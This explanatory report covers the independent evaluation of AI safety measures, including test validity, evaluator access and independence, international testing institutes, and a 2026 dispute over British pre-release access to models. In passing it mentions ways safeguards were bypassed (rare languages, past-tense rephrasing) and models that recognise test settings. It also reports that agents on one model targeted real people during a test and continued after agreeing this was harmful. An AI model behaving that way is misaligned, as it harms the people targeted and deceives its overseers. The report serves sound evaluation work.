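# Independent evaluation of AI safety measures across countries

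## What is evaluated and what a finding must show

Independent evaluation of AI safety measures examines whether they prevent the harm they are meant to prevent, and is done by people outside the company or government responsible for them. The measures range from training that makes a chatbot refuse to explain bomb-making to national laws and the agencies that enforce them. Government institutes, universities, non-profit groups and auditing firms carry out these evaluations. An evaluation is independent when the evaluators choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from those they assess or from whoever supplies the money, computers or access. A developer's test of its own product isn't independent, even if it is excellent, and neither is a university's test if the developer can veto the paper.

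Evidence of this kind is scarcer than the number of laws and company policies might suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published before December 2025, with guidance from over 100 experts, and concluded that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world "remains limited".

Suppose a company sells one chatbot in two countries. In country A, people write to it in English, and the law makes banks refund most victims of fraud, so victims report it. In country B, people write in a language with little text on the internet, banks owe victims nothing, and hardly anyone goes to the police. The company adds a filter that blocks requests that look like attempts at fraud, such as a request for a fake letter from a bank. It then announces, truthfully, that the filter blocked 95% of test requests.

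### Models, safeguards and programmes

A *model* is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. A *system* is the model together with its tools, filters, instructions and users. People in country A and country B use the model through an app with hidden instructions about tone, perhaps a web search tool, and now the fraud filter. An evaluator who sends requests straight to the model is testing something no customer uses. That may still be worth doing, since other companies may build products on the same model, but the result doesn't carry over to the app. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) makes this point about agents (systems that carry out tasks through tools), saying that tests through the developer's plain programming interface alone mischaracterise the safety of a model that will run as an agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a related mistake, which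 is relying on a safeguard that nobody has tested with the permissions and components of the deployed system.

A *safeguard* is a technical measure meant to prevent a harmful result, such as refusal training, a filter on requests or answers, or monitoring. Evaluators have to separate a safeguard's effect from everything else that affects the result. Suppose a fraud filter blocks 950 of 1,000 test requests. The testers switch it off and send the same 1,000 again, and the model refuses 930 of them because of its training. Only 70 requests would get a harmful answer without the filter, so it can have prevented at most 70 harmful answers, even though it blocked 950 requests.

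A *safety programme* is an organised set of measures that a developer or a state runs, together with the people, rules, money and decisions involved. The company's programme includes whoever updates the filter when scammers change tactics, the budget for testing in country B's language, and the manager who can (or can't) hold back a release. A state's programme might be a fraud law with a regulator and fines. It applies within a *jurisdiction*, a territory with its own law and authorities, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. Test requests can't show whether the manager would really hold back a release, so an evaluator also needs documents, interviews and a record of past decisions. Outsiders have done little of this work so far. Bengio and colleagues describe external assessments of whether developers keep to their own safety frameworks as limited, with no standardised external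 audits.

### Whether it exists, whether it performs, whether it reduced harm

The easiest thing to establish is whether a safety measure exists, because an evaluator can look up the law, policy or technical document. Many of the indicators in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rely on this kind of check, using legal databases, official directories, lists of companies that signed safety commitments, and the "system cards" in which developers describe a system and its tests. These checks are useful, and the answer is not always obvious, since a company may have switched on a filter only in a country where a regulator asked for it. But a legal database that lists a statute requiring testing before release does not show whether developers do the testing or how well they do it.

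Evaluators have to run a measure to learn whether it performs as described. They write requests, send them, score the answers and record the conditions. They also need to include harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything would stop all fraud but would also refuse a pensioner in country A who wants help with a genuine letter from her bank.

Whether the measure reduced harm is much harder to establish, because the answer depends on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the measure. Suppose reported fraud losses in country A rise from 100 million to 110 million in the year after the filter arrives. If losses were on course for 120 million and nothing else changed, the filter prevented 10 million in losses, even though the total rose. In country B, reported losses fall from 50 million to 40 million, but banks there began to delay large transfers that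 same year, and the delay may have caused the whole fall. *Causal attribution* means showing how much of an observed change a measure produced, by comparison with the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, for instance with difference-in-differences designs, which compare the change in a place that has the measure with the change in a similar place that doesn't.

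Each step therefore requires more evidence than the last. A filter must exist to perform, and one that does nothing under test is unlikely to prevent much fraud. But showing that a filter exists doesn't show that it performs well, and good performance under test doesn't show that it prevents fraud. For recent laws, the evidence mostly shows only that the measures exist. Bengio and colleagues list new requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California, and judge it too early to assess in detail how they will affect companies' practices or actual harm.

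### How a true 95% can leave fraud untouched

The testers in the company's announcement wrote blunt requests in English, such as "write a message that tricks someone into giving me their bank password". Their results don't show how well the filter works in country B's language. It may work less well there, since Bengio and colleagues cite research in which users bypassed safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in the training data. The announcement would still be true if the filter blocked 95% of requests in English and 40% in country B's language.

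Even in English, real fraud may not resemble the test cases. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam in which someone befriends a victim over weeks of messages and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers ran such conversations through three popular safety filters, Llama Guard 3, Google Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, which detected 0.0% of them. They attribute this mainly to the messages looking harmless, since each one is friendly chat and the harm lies in where the conversation is going. The filters may still be good at catching the explicit material that safeguards mostly target, such as hate speech, but a filter can score well on blunt requests and catch none of this particular fraud.

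Then there is persistence. A test usually counts requests, but a scammer only needs one to succeed. If every rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. (Real attempts aren't independent. A scammer who learns from each refusal will do better than that, and one who repeats the same doomed request will do worse.)

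A scammer blocked by one chatbot can switch to another company's or go back to human labour. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, working from scripts and playbooks. An organisation like that can keep operating when a chatbot refuses to help, at least for now.

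The test is still useful, though failures are more informative than passes here. If the filter had blocked only 20% of blunt English requests, that would have been enough to show it was poor, without any study of crime statistics. The same is true of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and look for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues point out that when a team finds no risk, this doesn't imply that the risk is low, particularly when the team had little access or time.

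### Four kinds of test

The 95% came from a *safeguard test*, in which evaluators try to get a harmful result past the protection. A *capability test* measures what the system can do at its best, such as whether it can write a convincing bank letter in country B's language at all. If it can't, the filter has little to prevent there. Capability tests depend on *elicitation*, which means prompting, equipping and configuring a model so that the test shows what it can do. If an evaluator puts little effort into the prompt, the model may write a clumsy letter, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

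A test of a model's inclinations, or *propensities*, examines what it tends to do when nobody asks it to cause harm. For example, if a firm in country A uses the chatbot to collect debts, the test might check whether it lies to debtors to get the money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes this from capability, since proof that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now more often tell test settings from real use, which is a particular problem for these tests because a model may behave well only when tested.

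The last kind of evaluation studies people. It measures *uplift*, the increase in what people can do with an AI system over what they can do without it. Researchers might ask volunteers to complete a task, give half of them a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, and compare the results. Asking users for their impressions is not enough. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, software developers believed that AI was speeding them up while it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks.

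Human studies can also measure the effect on targets. Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants exchange messages for a week with what they believed were two people, one of which was an AI agent. Participants complied with 46% of the agent's requests and 18% of the human operator's. The sample was small and the setting was a study rather than a real scam, so the exact gap is not very reliable. Still, the study provides evidence about human behaviour that test prompts cannot. Researchers can test safeguards the same way. In another study in Bengio and colleagues' review, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share that viewers identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%, though viewers still missed most of them.

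### Validity and the evaluation gap

Much of what went wrong with the 95% falls under *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Resistance to fraud is a construct. One check is to compare several tests. Different sets of fraud requests should rank filters in roughly the same order, and that order shouldn't simply match the one from a test of something else. If the fraud scores follow how rude the requests are, the test is measuring rudeness.

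Test designers often skip such checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving these out matters for small tests. If the filter blocked 95 of the company's 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the block rate would run from about 89% to 98%. With 950 of 1,000 blocked, it would narrow to roughly 93.5% to 96%.

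*Internal validity* is the degree to which a study's design supports its conclusion about the cases it studied. Suppose the company counts suspicious accounts in country A before and after it adds the filter, and the number halves. If the company also began to demand identity documents that month, the count cannot show that the filter caused the drop, even in country A. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test, such as in country B, next year, or against scammers who have had time to adapt.

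Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. They trace it to three limitations. One is that many benchmarks don't accurately measure the ability they claim to, for example because a model can use a shortcut to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Another is that developers may have trained the model on the test questions, which inflates its score.

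Benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. Language models that researchers tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. The closest real parallel to the fraud filter is probably software that detects deepfakes (fake video, images or audio of real people). It performs about 50% worse on deepfakes from the real world than on the usual benchmarks.

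Evaluations are also limited because nobody can anticipate every way a system will fail. Researchers have bypassed safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense, which most people would not have thought to test.

An evaluation has *reproducibility* if another team that repeats it gets the same result. To repeat the fraud filter evaluation, that team would need the requests, the exact version of the system, the settings and the scoring method. The scoring method often involves a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's answers or actions. A judge model that handles country B's language badly could mark a usable scam letter as a refusal, and a second team with a different judge would get a different number.

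*Comparability* means that a difference between two results reflects what was tested rather than how it was tested. If evaluators in country A report 95% and evaluators in country B report 80%, the filter may be weaker in country B, or the second team may have allowed more attempts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, so the format alone could account for the whole 15-point difference.

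### Why borders matter

Developers in a few countries build most of the leading models. Of the notable models of 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and harm can occur far from where the system was built or tested.

The systems work better in some places than in others. In one study in the same review, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Fraud filters have much the same problem because a convincing scam depends on local details, such as which bank people trust, how an official letter begins, and what a relative in trouble would ask for.

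What a filter should block depends partly on local law. High-pressure investment advertising may be legal in country A and a crime in country B, so a filter that blocks it would be correct only in country B. Law and custom also affect the outcome data. Country A's fraud figures may be fairly complete because its banks refund victims, while country B's could rise simply because people start to report fraud. Even the better figures are incomplete. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm.

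Evaluators are unevenly spread as well. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body, some of which work together internationally. A country without one has to decide how far to rely on findings from abroad, and schemes for grading evidence can help it decide. The essay recommends balancing standardised tests with tests that fit local languages, cultures and norms, which is difficult. If both countries use the same English test set, their scores will be comparable, but country B's will measure the wrong thing. If country B's evaluators write their own requests, in their own language and about their own banks, the score will be relevant there but not comparable with country A's 95%.

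## Evaluating bodies, their independence and their access

Country B's evaluators can write excellent fraud requests in their own language, but they will learn little without access to the model, which only the company can give them before release. They also need enough time to test it and the freedom to publish a bad score. How much access, time and freedom they get depends on what kind of body they work for, who pays for the work, and whether any law requires the company to give them access.

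### State institutes, non-profits, auditors and universities

The best-funded evaluators are state institutes, and the largest is probably Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests touching on national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. The government renamed the institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the new name reflects a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

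The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put AISI's government backing at £360 million in May 2026, and Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026) reported another 120 million in October. (Reid's article gives the sum in euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds better.) The October announcement also included up to 200 million in free model use from OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, for a new biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory is separate from AISI, so the companies aren't funding their testers, but the government that tests them is now due to receive resources from them.

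Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. By 2026 it had evaluated more than 30 frontier models (the most capable of their time), according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. AISI lists itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, so it is independent of OpenAI but not of British ministers. If it assessed Britain's own AI rules, the government would be evaluating its own policy.

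The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits within NIST, the federal standards agency. The Star put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million. The British £360 million isn't a yearly figure, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large on any reading. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's mandate to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. It also lists national aims for CAISI's work abroad, including to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A country that relies on CAISI's measurements should know that the agency also has a diplomatic role, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong.

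Singapore's institute began in 2024 within a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Kenya also have institutes. So do China and India, which are not part of the international network described below. Unlike these institutes, the EU AI Office is a regulator as well as a tester. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

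Outside government, the best-known tester is probably METR, a non-profit research group in California that measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. It relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies, though it has used free model access and computing credits. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Commercial auditors work under contracts that may give them access to documents no university would see, but their client is usually the developer. University groups choose their own questions and rely on grants, donated credits and their own computers. They mostly test models after release, with the same access as any other customer.

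### The international network

Ten of the state bodies work together in a network formed in November 2024. NIST credits CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, with founding it. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done. That month CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members agreed on for automated tests and questions they had not settled.

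The UK coordinates the network. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that Britain had promised to publish best practice in July, and the members met in Seoul that month as they completed their first guidance document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as advice for third-party evaluators on setting objectives, eliciting a model's abilities, keeping logs, and making results comparable. In a companion essay on what evaluators should disclose, Canada's institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, with exceptions for material such as chemical-weapons test questions or working methods for bypassing safeguards. An evaluator may therefore have good reasons to withhold part of a result, so a gap in a published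 report doesn't prove that a developer censored it.

Britain also cooperates outside the network. In November 2026 its AI minister and the digitalisation minister of Norway, which isn't a member, agreed to explore sharing practice on security, testing and evaluation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

### Who controls the test

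Members of a network can take part in the same evaluation but have very different amounts of control over it. The most detailed attempt to measure this difference is the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence). Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, built it to examine the resources an evaluation depends on, such as computing power, access to models, test data and funding. They argue that independent evaluators need both the freedom to choose methods and publish and the means to run and repeat their tests over time.

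The framework divides *power* into design authority, which means deciding what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, money and model access. Design authority can be split. Suppose country A's institute invites country B's to join a test of the fraud filter. Country B writes 100 requests about its own banks, so it has authority over content. Country A decides what counts as a usable scam letter, picks the judge model and analyses the scores, so it has authority over the framework. Country A also runs everything on its own account. Country B has contributed something essential, but it can't rerun the test when the company updates the filter, or check whether the judge model understood its language.

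*Access* covers the terms on which evaluators get their resources, including who is eligible, how long they have access, whether they can renew it, and what they may publish. *Adequacy* means that the arrangements are good enough for the evaluation's purpose, both technically and in how they fit local conditions. *Independence* is the evaluator's ability to choose targets, publish and continue working without anyone else's approval.

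Adan and colleagues divide power over evaluation into designing tests and running them, which gives four possible arrangements. An institution that does neither is in "extractive collaboration", supplying data or labour for someone else's evaluation. One that designs tests but depends on others to run them is in "dependent innovation". One that controls both but lacks the money or staff to go further has "constrained independence". In the fourth arrangement, an institution runs tests that someone else designed.

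Adan and colleagues assessed 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. For one of them, Uhura, the African research community Masakhane translated two English benchmarks into six African languages. Masakhane controlled the design, but it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. Adan and colleagues rate Uhura's independence as partial. They rate the independence of SAfriSenti, a South African university project on the sentiment of tweets, as high. Its researchers labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages with the help of volunteers, using university computers and some paid cloud services, and had no outside funding.

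No project with design authority alone had more than partial independence. The authors concede that their definitions partly build in this link between infrastructure and independence, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but a company's credits as only partly so. On that basis, they give a high rating to Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that used about 20 hours of grant-funded processor time. Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti also had an easier task than someone testing a commercial chatbot, because neither needed a company to open up a closed model.

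Money and hardware don't fully explain who gets to design and analyse studies, though. In a study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, a Barcelona team did all the computing on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The African hospitals supplied the scans, but the paper records no role for them in the design or analysis.

The published terms of access programmes make it hard to plan beyond one project. None of the programmes the African projects used renews automatically, so researchers must apply again, and approval is often at the provider's discretion. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. Adan and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that people who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. A researcher who uses six months of credits to measure the fraud filter may therefore have to ask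 the company she has just criticised for more credits to measure it again.

### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

To test whether poverty explains the African results, Adan and colleagues coded the role of each institute in the network's three published joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not join the third, so there are 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it joined. The table shows how many exercises each institute had a recorded role in, and what it did in them.

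| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Ran models | Led | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

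Every institute that led an exercise or one of its strands also ran models in it. Roles varied more among the other participants. The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in the third exercise but has no recorded part in designing them. France and Australia contributed new parts in both of the later exercises, but only Australia ran models in both.

Kenya's role grew from one exercise to the next. In the multilingual exercise, its staff scored responses in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language, while Singapore ran the tests on its own platform. In the agents exercise, Kenya's staff built ten new tasks, with tools, on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring framework. France was the only other non-lead institute to contribute new tasks. Of the four non-lead institutes that made substantial design contributions to that exercise, only Kenya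 has no documented model runs.

Canada has none either, so national wealth alone is a poor explanation. Canada's staff translated and scored material in Cantonese and Farsi and wrote up the results for both languages, much as Kenya's staff did for Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues caution that they can't tell from the records whether Canada or Kenya chose these roles or had no alternative. An institute with good linguists and few engineers might sensibly specialise and leave the computing to Singapore. "Not documented" also means only that the reports don't mention a role, and they may describe the leads' work more fully than that of other participants. The pilot report names only its three leads, so seven of the 29 records hold no information about roles. The finding about Canada and Kenya therefore rests on two exercises.

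The automated scoring in the agents exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one strand, get direct access to the models, and keep the right to reuse the tests it helped build. These changes would be cheap compared with building a new institute.

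### The AEF-1 conditions

PAAI is about whether an evaluator can get a workable arrangement at all. The AEF-1 standard covers the next step by setting minimum operating conditions for an individual evaluation by an outside party. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published the first version in December 2025.

As Adan and colleagues summarise the standard, evaluators need sufficient technical access, which means at least the ability to send the model any request, and ideally access to its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore, since a tester who can run through a fixed list only once can't follow up a surprising answer. They need enough time, and "analytic autonomy", or control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The standard also requires openness about the method.

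For the 95% figure, these conditions rule out several arrangements that a company might call independent. A university that receives a list of 1,000 approved requests doesn't have open-ended access. A tester who gets the filter on Friday for a launch on Monday doesn't have enough time, no matter how good the access is. A tester lacks autonomy if the company may rewrite the summary, even if every number in the tables is correct.

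In Adan and colleagues' sample, none of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all of the conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would, so this isn't a judgement on the quality of the work. They criticise the standard because organisations that already have computers and access drafted most of it, and it may assume things that other evaluators don't have. An evaluation can also meet every condition once and never be repeated, which is a problem for a product that changes monthly.

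### What each level of access can establish

With query access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, as any customer can. This is enough to prove a failure, since a single usable scam letter shows that the filter can miss scam letters. It is much less useful for explaining why a safety measure worked. In the earlier example, an evaluator with query access would see that 950 requests were blocked, but not that the model refuses 930 without the filter.

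To get the second number, the tester needs a version with the safeguard switched off. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes testing under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Tests like these can show what an attacker could do if the protections failed, and people do find ways around them. They reveal little about what ordinary customers would encounter, so an evaluator wants both versions. Developers have reason to be nervous about giving evaluators the version without filters, because it is the one criminals would most want.

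After agents running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, targeted real people during a test, AISI analysed the raw reasoning the model wrote out before answering. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers also asked the model direct questions to compare its reasoning, stated views and actions. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry on with it, so its answers to direct questions alone would have wrongly reassured an evaluator.

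However, written reasoning may not accurately reflect what goes on inside the network. Access to the internals means access to the network's weights (the numbers set during training) and to its activity as it processes a request. With this access, an evaluator can look for signs that the model recognises a test, or retrain it briefly to see how easily its refusals can be removed. Adan and colleagues cite research arguing that query access is insufficient for many rigorous audits, but they also note that this depends on the property being tested. For example, an evaluator doesn't need the weights to check whether a model refuses harmless questions.

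Outside evaluators can use company records to find out what users and staff did. Logs can show how often real users got past a fraud filter and how long staff took to fix a known weakness. Minutes and emails can show whether a manager who was supposed to hold back a release ever did so. Evaluators still have to judge whether the records are complete, because the company usually decides which documents to create and which to hand over.

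An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for months, with access to its staff, systems and internal discussions. She could see models that the company uses internally and hasn't released, attend the meeting where managers discuss her findings, and notice that a test ran on a different version from the one about to ship. Querying a model from outside would reveal none of this. But she depends on the company, which controls her pass, her account and probably some of what she may repeat outside. Meredith Whittaker, a researcher whom Adan and colleagues draw on, argued in 2021 that people who rely on industry's infrastructure come under pressure to avoid unwelcome findings even when nobody censors them. An embedded evaluator would be more exposed to this pressure than almost anyone, so it matters a great deal whether someone other than the company pays her and whether she has a written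 right to publish.

### Voluntary agreements and the EU's legal powers

Voluntary access can work well. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but held it back from general release. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star, and published its findings within six days. Farrell (2026) reports in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Two days after the results came out, the British government wrote to business leaders about the risk.

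AISI's August incident report and its later study of Mythos 5 also criticized a model that AISI relies on the company to provide voluntarily. This is decent evidence against the worry that testers with voluntary access will withhold unwelcome findings, although outsiders can't tell how many findings a tester decided not to pursue.

The public doesn't always know what AISI has tested. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So if a developer refuses access, the public may not hear of it. The government doesn't apply this policy very strictly, though. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations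 with early access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question or to investigate large-scale ("systemic") risks from the most capable models. The office can do the work itself or appoint independent experts. It may request access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

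Developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories with the most capable models commit to having those models tested by qualified, independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. After release, signatories are to give outside evaluators free access for research, including to the version with the fewest safety measures, and not to retaliate against testers who act responsibly. As written, this goes further than the query access that most university groups get. But the company still selects the evaluators, and the strength of these commitments depends largely on how loosely it interprets words such as "qualified" and "adequate".

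Legal power is of limited use without people who can run the tests. Farrell describes how AISI can offer technical experts double the usual civil-service salary by counting the cost as research spending. In April 2026, technology specialists at the AI Office were on one-year contracts, renewable up to a total of six years, and the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty after a recruitment that began in late 2024. He concludes that Europe should combine British expertise with EU enforcement. That seems right, but better salaries wouldn't change the fact that the EU law applies only to models that developers place on the EU market. A developer that keeps a model inside the United States probably keeps it out of the AI Office's reach too.

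### The dispute over British access in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched its next model, Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, for a set of approved American organisations. The Financial Times reported that AISI hadn't received it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, ahead of its public release the week before.

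On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report, which attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

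An unnamed senior US official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The security argument is serious because Mythos Preview found thousands of weaknesses in widely used software, and each person with access to such a model before those weaknesses are fixed is another possible source of a leak. However, AISI had handled the earlier models without any reported leak to an attacker, and British hospitals and banks also need the warning because they run much of the same software.

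The official also said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished testing the model.

The request may not be why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. The company launched the model more than three weeks before the request became public, and Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. Despite the timing, the evidence that this was punishment for AISI's critical report in August is weak, because nobody outside the United States received the model. AISI made the same point in a September letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, and added that it was talking daily with Anthropic and other companies.

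Reports differ on how much pressure there was. Stan describes a request, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that the White House ordered companies to stop sharing. A company could formally refuse a request, but might not have felt very free to do so after June, when the government imposed temporary export restrictions that barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

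On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times ran Reuters' account of that report as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters. Butcher, also relaying the Telegraph's report, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

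Narayan gave the British account the next day, in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He said that the government had worked with Washington and the developers for weeks to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called this a reversal of a White House ban. However, ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1. Narayan named only Google's model, whereas the request that Politico reported concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so it remained unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

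Narayan told reporters he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. The press appears to have reported no further developments in the dispute by early December 2026.

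## Testing an AI system directly

Suppose country B's evaluators do get six weeks of access. The banking regulator has asked them whether the company's model can write a letter in the local language that customers would believe came from their bank. A local university has published 200 letter-writing tasks that seem to fit. The evaluators have to turn those tasks into a number the regulator can act on, and they can make mistakes at every step.

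Two voluntary official documents set out the steps for automated evaluation, in which software (often a judge model) scores the answers without a person judging each one. CAISI released the first, a draft called NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on it. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of state institutes, finished the second, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the American draft.

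The network's document doesn't cover safeguard tests, agents, inclinations or human uplift, and it doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. An evaluator who wants to check the claim that the fraud filter blocks 95% of requests will therefore find no procedure there. Many of its practices also apply to agents, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) says the members will turn to agents next. Guidance on inclinations is badly needed too. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an AISI report on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly does things its operators don't want. AISI complained that many of these tests rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions.

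### From a decision to a set of tasks

Evaluators start with the decision that the test will inform. France's institute, whose advice the AI Security Institute summarises, tells them to establish who will make that decision and which results would change it. For example, Country B's regulator might plan to make banks phone customers before large transfers if the model succeeds in more than half of the tasks. If the evaluators don't ask about this beforehand, they could spend six weeks on the test and report a score of 50% to a regulator that doesn't know whether that is high.

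The decision also determines what kind of performance to measure. Fraud gangs have time to work on their prompts, so the regulator needs to know how good the model's best letters are. A bank that wants to use the same model for its own letters would care more about the typical ones.

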